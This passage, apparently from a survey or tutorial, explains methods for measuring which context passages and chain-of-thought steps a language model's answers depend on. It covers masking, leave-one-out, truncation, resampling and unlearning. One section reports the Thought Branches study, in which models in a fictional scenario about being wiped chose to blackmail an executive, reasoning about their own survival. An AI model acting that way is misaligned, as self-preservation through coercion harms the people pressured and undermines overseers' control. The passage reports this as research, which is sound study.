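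Yuan and colleagues looked for copies of the fact instead of similar text. Their program has a model write down the fact that a region supplies, along with its key words or numbers. It then searches the document for candidates, asks the model whether each one establishes the same fact by itself, and hides all the regions that pass. For the three models with full results, this lowered the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%. The method closed 78% of the gap between hiding only the marked region and hiding every annotated copy.

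The program still found only about 55% of the pages that contained a copy, and about a third of the pages it selected contained none. A cruder rule, hiding every block of text that contains a key word or number, stopped the models from answering correctly at least as often. But it hid three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were known copies, because a figure like "41%" can have several unrelated meanings in one report. When a rule hides that much, a model may fail because the rule hid some other fact it needed.

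### When the copy is in the model

Masking cannot remove a copy of a fact from the model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Suppose *Halden* were a famous film and the model had already learned where the director was born. The table below compares this invented case with the earlier ones.

| Case | No sentences | b alone | Full passage | Full passage without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
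| One statement of the birthplace (a, b) | .20 | .85 | .95 | .20 |
| Two statements (a, b, c) | .20 | .85 | .95 | .95 |
| One statement, and the model remembers (a, b) | .90 | .93 | .95 | .91 |

Leave-one-out gives b scores of .75, 0 and .04. The scores in the second and third rows are similarly low, although the second model depends on the passage and the third hardly does. The probability with b alone is even more misleading, because it is highest in the third row, where b makes the least difference. The column for no sentences, v(∅), distinguishes the second row from the third.

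Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by controlling what a model had learned. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each question came with six segments: three were from those texts, and three drew on texts not used in this training. They compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after the training.

The rankings changed considerably after training. Agreement between the rankings before and after was between .34 and .56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The three methods that use the probability of the answer also tended to give lower scores after training. Scores from the fourth method, TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states, changed only slightly.

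Trinh and colleagues count this instability as a failure because they think a segment that supports the answer should get a high score whether or not the model had already learned the fact it contains. That is reasonable for someone who wants to check the answer. But a lower score could be correct if the goal is to measure what the model used, since a model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage.

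They also tested whether the scores could identify which segments came from the training texts. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the labels only record which segments were in the training texts, and a model trained on a segment can still rely on the copy in its input when it answers. The result shows that you can't tell from a low score whether a segment is irrelevant or already familiar to the model.

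### Telling memory from the passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer came from. They gave models questions with five retrieved passages and looked for answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

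In *Halden*, this would mean changing b to "born in Denmark" and c to "Danish by birth". Every copy of the fact has to change. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that read the correct year in the title then seemed to have remembered it. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the number of answers they attributed to memory.

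After the correction, memory accounted for 1.2% of answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% from the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and 15.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, even though no passage contained the number any longer.

The test is good but imperfect, because a model may use a passage and still reject an implausible edit. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer contained the false number, the true one and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as following the passage, while human judges often attributed them to memory.

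They then compared ten ways of detecting answers from memory without editing anything. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Random guessing scores .5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the disputed number | .697 to .877 |
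| Removing all the passages at once | .619 to .751 |
| Leave-one-out, by passage | .541 to .667 |
| ContextCite (Qwen2.5-7B only) | .507 |

Leave-one-out did slightly better than chance, and ContextCite's result was indistinguishable from chance. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deletion is the wrong test, because removing one passage weakens the support for every possible number at once and doesn't make the model choose between them. If the other passages repeat the fact, or the model remembers it, the answer's probability hardly changes, even if the answer came from the removed passage.

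The most useful information came from the model's predictions before it saw any passage, that is, from v(∅) and its distance from v(N). Measures taken only with the passages present were almost useless, because a model that is sure of a remembered date looks much the same as one that has just read it.

Even a high v(∅) doesn't show that a model answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the number for 220 of the answers without a passage. When the passages gave a false number, it followed them in 191 of those cases and relied on memory in 29. The detector therefore measures whether a model can recall an answer more than whether it relied on memory to give it. Across all six models, at most 45% of the answers the detector flagged came from memory, which Abbas and colleagues consider too low to act on.

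### An answer that needs no passage

Insertion has its own difficulty with such questions, because the greedy rule always finds a best sentence. Perez and colleagues give an example from RACE in which a question about a passage on deserts asks which statement is not true: that humans are the greatest makers of deserts, that deserts have no living things, that deserts have been growing quickly, or that their size is always changing. Four search agents each picked a sentence to support a different option. The judge chose the statement about living things whichever sentence it saw.

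That was the correct answer, but Perez and colleagues attribute the choice to the option's wording rather than to the passage or remembered facts about deserts. Statements with phrases such as "there aren't any" are often false, so the option stands out when a question asks for something untrue. They saw the same behaviour in several other questions.

An insertion run for this answer would still return a sentence. It might well be the one that says many desert plants have needles instead of leaves, which a person would cite against the claim that nothing lives there. The explanation would be short and convincing, but the model would give the same answer from any of the other sentences alone as it does from that one.

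For this reason, an insertion result should always include v(∅). If "no living things" has a probability of .90 with no passage and .92 with the sentence about plants, the sentence adds only .02, but reporting the .92 alone would make it look decisive.

The problem extends beyond a few odd questions. The judge that Perez and colleagues trained on short RACE passages got 44.1% of the questions right when it read long ones in full. A model that saw only the questions and answer options got 40.2%, and guessing would give 25%. On average, reading the long passage helped little, but a search would still have found a best sentence for every question.

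A high v(∅) also doesn't show why a model can answer without the passage. The model may have memorized the fact, or the question may reveal the answer. Rewording the options would help separate these explanations. If the false statement about deserts read "Deserts are lifeless", a model that has learned about desert plants should still choose it, while one that relies on the phrase "there aren't any" might not.

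The result also depends on the stopping rule. On the desert question, a search that checks v(∅) before adding anything would stop at once and return an empty set, which is correct because the answer doesn't depend on the passage. A search that always picks two sentences would return two that the model doesn't need.

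## When the sentences are the model's own written reasoning

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then answers from those steps as well as from the question, so we can ask which of them the answer rests on. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 4 pens and 2 loose pens, and a model works out the total like this:

1. "12 boxes of 4 pens make 48 pens."
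2. "With the 2 loose pens, that makes 50."
3. "Let me check: 12 × 4 = 48, and 48 + 2 = 50."

Both kinds of test can also be applied to a model's written chain of reasoning. In a truncation test, researchers show the model longer and longer opening parts of the chain, making it answer immediately after each, until they find the shortest part that gives the answer. This method adds steps in a fixed order, so it can't skip useless ones. In a leave-one-out test, they delete one step from the complete chain and make the model answer from the rest.

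Truncating a chain keeps the input close to what the model has already read, much as leave-one-out usually does with a passage. While writing the chain, the model had every opening part of it as input, so the only unusual thing is having to answer suddenly. In contrast, the model never had a version of the chain with a sentence missing from the middle as input.

### Cutting the chain short

The truncation test dates from 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The chains averaged four sentences, and the test began with an empty chain. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. After algebra, the model relied on its reasoning most on a set of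 logic questions, but the reasoning raised its accuracy on them by only one point.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran both truncation and leave-one-out on the much longer chains of four reasoning models. They used 60 grade-school problems from a dataset called GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model tried every problem three times, which gave 1,880 correct chains. If a chain has N steps and k is the smallest number of opening steps from which the model gives the correct answer, then

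redundancy = 1 − k/N

The last column of the table gives the leave-one-out result, the share of single steps whose deletion changed the answer.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Redundancy | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 3.0% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 0.1% |
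| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 4.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 0.2% |

In six of the eight rows, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. But the test didn't include zero steps, so we can't tell whether that step helped or the model could have answered from the question alone. In one 86-step chain, the problem was to find a + b, given that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b. The answer is 0, which a capable model might well give without writing any reasoning. The remedy is to report v(∅), just as it is for answers that don't need the passage.

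The definition also counts the first correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently a step later, so a lucky guess makes a chain look more redundant. It can understate redundancy too. In a 45-step chain about number bases, the model got the right answer only with all 45 steps, so the redundancy was zero. This shows the last step was needed, but some of the other 44 could still have been useless.

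Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, GPT-4o mini, answering from the same opening parts. Redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3's reasoning on MATH-500, it fell from 90.9% to 31.0%. A different model therefore needs much of the text that seems redundant for Qwen3, perhaps because Qwen3 can do the remaining work without writing it down.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, included the zero-step test and dropped every chain for a question the model could already answer correctly without one. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model tended to reach its answer suddenly. The largest rise came after 43–68% of the chain with gpt-oss-20b,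 depending on the dataset, but after only 13–23% with a Gemma 4 model. Even on questions they can't answer correctly without a chain, models often keep writing long after their answer has settled, though how long depends heavily on the model.

Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. To check this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for a set of hard competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the turning point, but in only 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers up to that point and cut off the rest of the chain.

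But when they altered half of the numbers in the later part, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still reading those steps. Many of those steps are checks, which leave the answer unchanged when they find no mistake. Concluding that such checks are therefore useless is the hindsight mistake De Cao and colleagues described.

### Deleting one step

Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps one at a time, and only 205 of the deletions changed the answer. The highest share of deletions that changed the answer in any row of the table is 8.9%. They conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable. This is right, but it doesn't mean that a model could do without 90% of its steps at once, or that those steps did nothing.

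In the pen example, deleting any one step leaves the number 50 in the reasoning. Steps 2 and 3 both state it, so either can be deleted without losing it, as with a fact repeated in a passage. Step 1 looks dispensable for a different reason: the model used the 48 to work out the 50, but removing the 48 after the 50 has been written doesn't change the answer.

Long chains restate their results in this way. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's steps on MATH-500, that was always enough to recover the answer, and often the first step alone was enough too. If either end of a chain is enough, deleting any one step is unlikely to change much. Their prompt also told the model that one step had been removed, which may have led it to fill the gap. And they counted a step as critical only if deleting it changed the answer, regardless of how far the model's confidence fell.

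Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, dealt with repetition by testing each step in two settings. They replaced a step s with a version s′ in which the numbers were slightly wrong. They did this once after the original earlier steps, C, and once after earlier steps whose numbers they had also altered, C′. In both cases, they asked for the answer immediately after the step:

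necessity = v(C, s) − v(C, s′)

sufficiency = v(C′, s) − v(C′, s′)

A step's score is the average size of the two differences. In the pen example, the check in step 3 would have low necessity, because step 2 already gives 50. But if the earlier steps wrongly led to 49, the check would be the only source of the right number, so an answer of 50 would show that the model can use the check. Asking for the answer immediately also prevents later steps from hiding the effect.

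The two measures often disagreed about the same step, so either one alone would have missed some of the steps that mattered. In the 2026 update of the results, about 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems scored .005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Zhai and colleagues tested different models, but these figures suggest that a test that allows for repetition finds far fewer idle steps than 90%. A low score still doesn't prove that a step is idle, because a plan may shape later steps without immediately making the answer more likely.

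### What is left when no more steps can go

We can also delete steps cumulatively, rather than deleting one and putting it back. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer. They search for one by backward elimination, accepting a deletion only if the answer stays the same and stopping when any further deletion would change it.

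The experiment covered four models, including GPT-5, and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the core contained 53% of the steps, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 on GSM8K to 66% for a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems.

The core gave the same answer as the full chain 86% of the time. The figure should be 100%, because the procedure accepts only deletions that keep the answer. Perhaps some answers changed when the researchers ran the model again.

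Another comparison shows that steps with low leave-one-out scores can't always be deleted together. Chowdhury and Manocha found that the answer stayed the same 47% of the time when they removed half of the steps at random. It stayed the same 70% of the time when they scored every step once by leave-one-out and removed the lowest-scoring half, and 79% of the time when they rescored the remaining steps after each deletion. This is probably partly because scoring only once can lead to removing both copies of a repeated step, as it would have with the two statements of Lind's birthplace.

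There can be more than one core. In the pen example, step 2 and step 3 might each be a core, and the order of deletion determines which one remains. The search also doesn't always find the smallest core.

The results of the two studies are also hard to reconcile. Both tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model on GSM8K. Chowdhury and Manocha found cores that kept 49% of its steps, while Zhai and colleagues found that the first 32% or so was enough. The shortest sufficient opening of a chain is itself a sufficient set, so the smallest sufficient set for that chain can't be larger. Either the search for cores often missed smaller ones, or the two teams' chains and ways of dividing them into steps differed too much to compare. A claim like "half of this reasoning is unnecessary" therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model.

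### Letting the model write on

Deleting a sentence from a passage doesn't change the other sentences, because the whole passage was written before the model read it. In a chain of thought, the model wrote each step partly in response to the earlier ones. To find out what a step did, we therefore have to remove both that step and everything after it, then let the model continue from there, just as we would have to rerun a search agent without a document it had read.

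Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, which let the model write something else there. They then compared the final answers:

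importance of a sentence = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after this sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as those proportions become more different. Only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning count, since a paraphrase would show little about the original sentence's effect.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of eventually getting the right answer rose sharply. Truncating the reasoning there misses this effect, because the model has to answer before it has done the calculation.

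The same thing happened across the 20 chains. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let the model continue writing, plans and changes of approach mattered more than calculations. Both results can be right, since a plan determines which calculation the model does and the calculation supplies the number. The sample is small, though, and the model was unsure on these problems, where a change of plan is most likely to change the result.

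Resampling has its own form of the repetition problem, because the model can write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They tested four models on a story in which an AI system learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

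Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences stating plans took more attempts to remove and had larger effects. With only a single round of resampling, all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important.

The result for plans may be partly an artifact of the method. To measure the effect of a plan to threaten the executive, Macar and colleagues kept only the continuations in which nothing like that plan appeared again. A model that goes on to blackmail someone will usually write such a plan first, so this selection alone removes many of the blackmail cases. The finding about survival is more reliable, since a model can write a threat without mentioning its own survival.

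They also compared sentences the model might have written at that point with sentences from elsewhere, such as handwritten doubts about the plan. The model's own alternatives sometimes eliminated blackmail, while the outside sentences had almost no effect. This is another form of the off-distribution problem. A model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning, and a researcher could then wrongly conclude that such thoughts don't matter.

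Even when continuing from a step clearly helps, the model might have been able to find everything in that step again. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems (178 model-problem pairs). Bulut cut chains of reasoning at various points and let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. A sudden rise in success may mean only that the remaining work now fits within this limit, rather than a breakthrough, so Bulut compared these continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens.

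Only one of the 178 pairs still looked like a breakthrough that a fresh start could not match. The earlier reasoning still helped, since continuing from it beat starting again in each of nine cases with long chains and an exact comparison. With a larger allowance, fresh attempts usually succeeded too, so the reasoning had mostly saved work. A step can therefore matter a great deal to one chain without being necessary for the answer, which the model would often have reached another way.

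### Off the page but still in the model

Deleting a step, like masking a sentence in a passage, leaves the model's parametric memory intact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Their method works as follows:

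1. Have the model write a chain and answer a multiple-choice question, then split the chain into sentences.
2. Train the model briefly to make the content words of one sentence less likely, while keeping its behaviour on sentences from other chains close to what it was.
3. Ask the question again without letting the model write a chain, and see whether the answer changes.
4. Return to the original model and repeat this for each of the other sentences.

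The experiments used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four datasets of science, sports and general-knowledge questions. They included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain of reasoning. The whole chain would therefore count as redundant in every case under a truncation test that started with an empty chain.

Yet erasing at least one step from the parameters changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasing steps changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into a written step did. So a model may not need to read a chain that still contains information it uses. This is a serious objection to treating redundant steps as unfaithful.

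The erasure was fairly precise. Answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same 95–99% of the time, and scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points. But a question counts as changed if erasing any of its steps changes the answer, and a typical chain had about five steps. If accidental changes were independent and as common as on the other questions, they alone would cause between 2% and 23% of questions to count as changed. They could explain part of the result, but hardly the highest figures.

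When erasing a step doesn't change the answer, Tutek and colleagues point out that the erasure may have failed, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the step may have played no part. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on how often the chains are faithful. They also asked people to rate how well 100 of the steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only .15 with the effect of erasing the steps, so people can't easily tell which steps mattered from reading an explanation, even one the model wrote itself.
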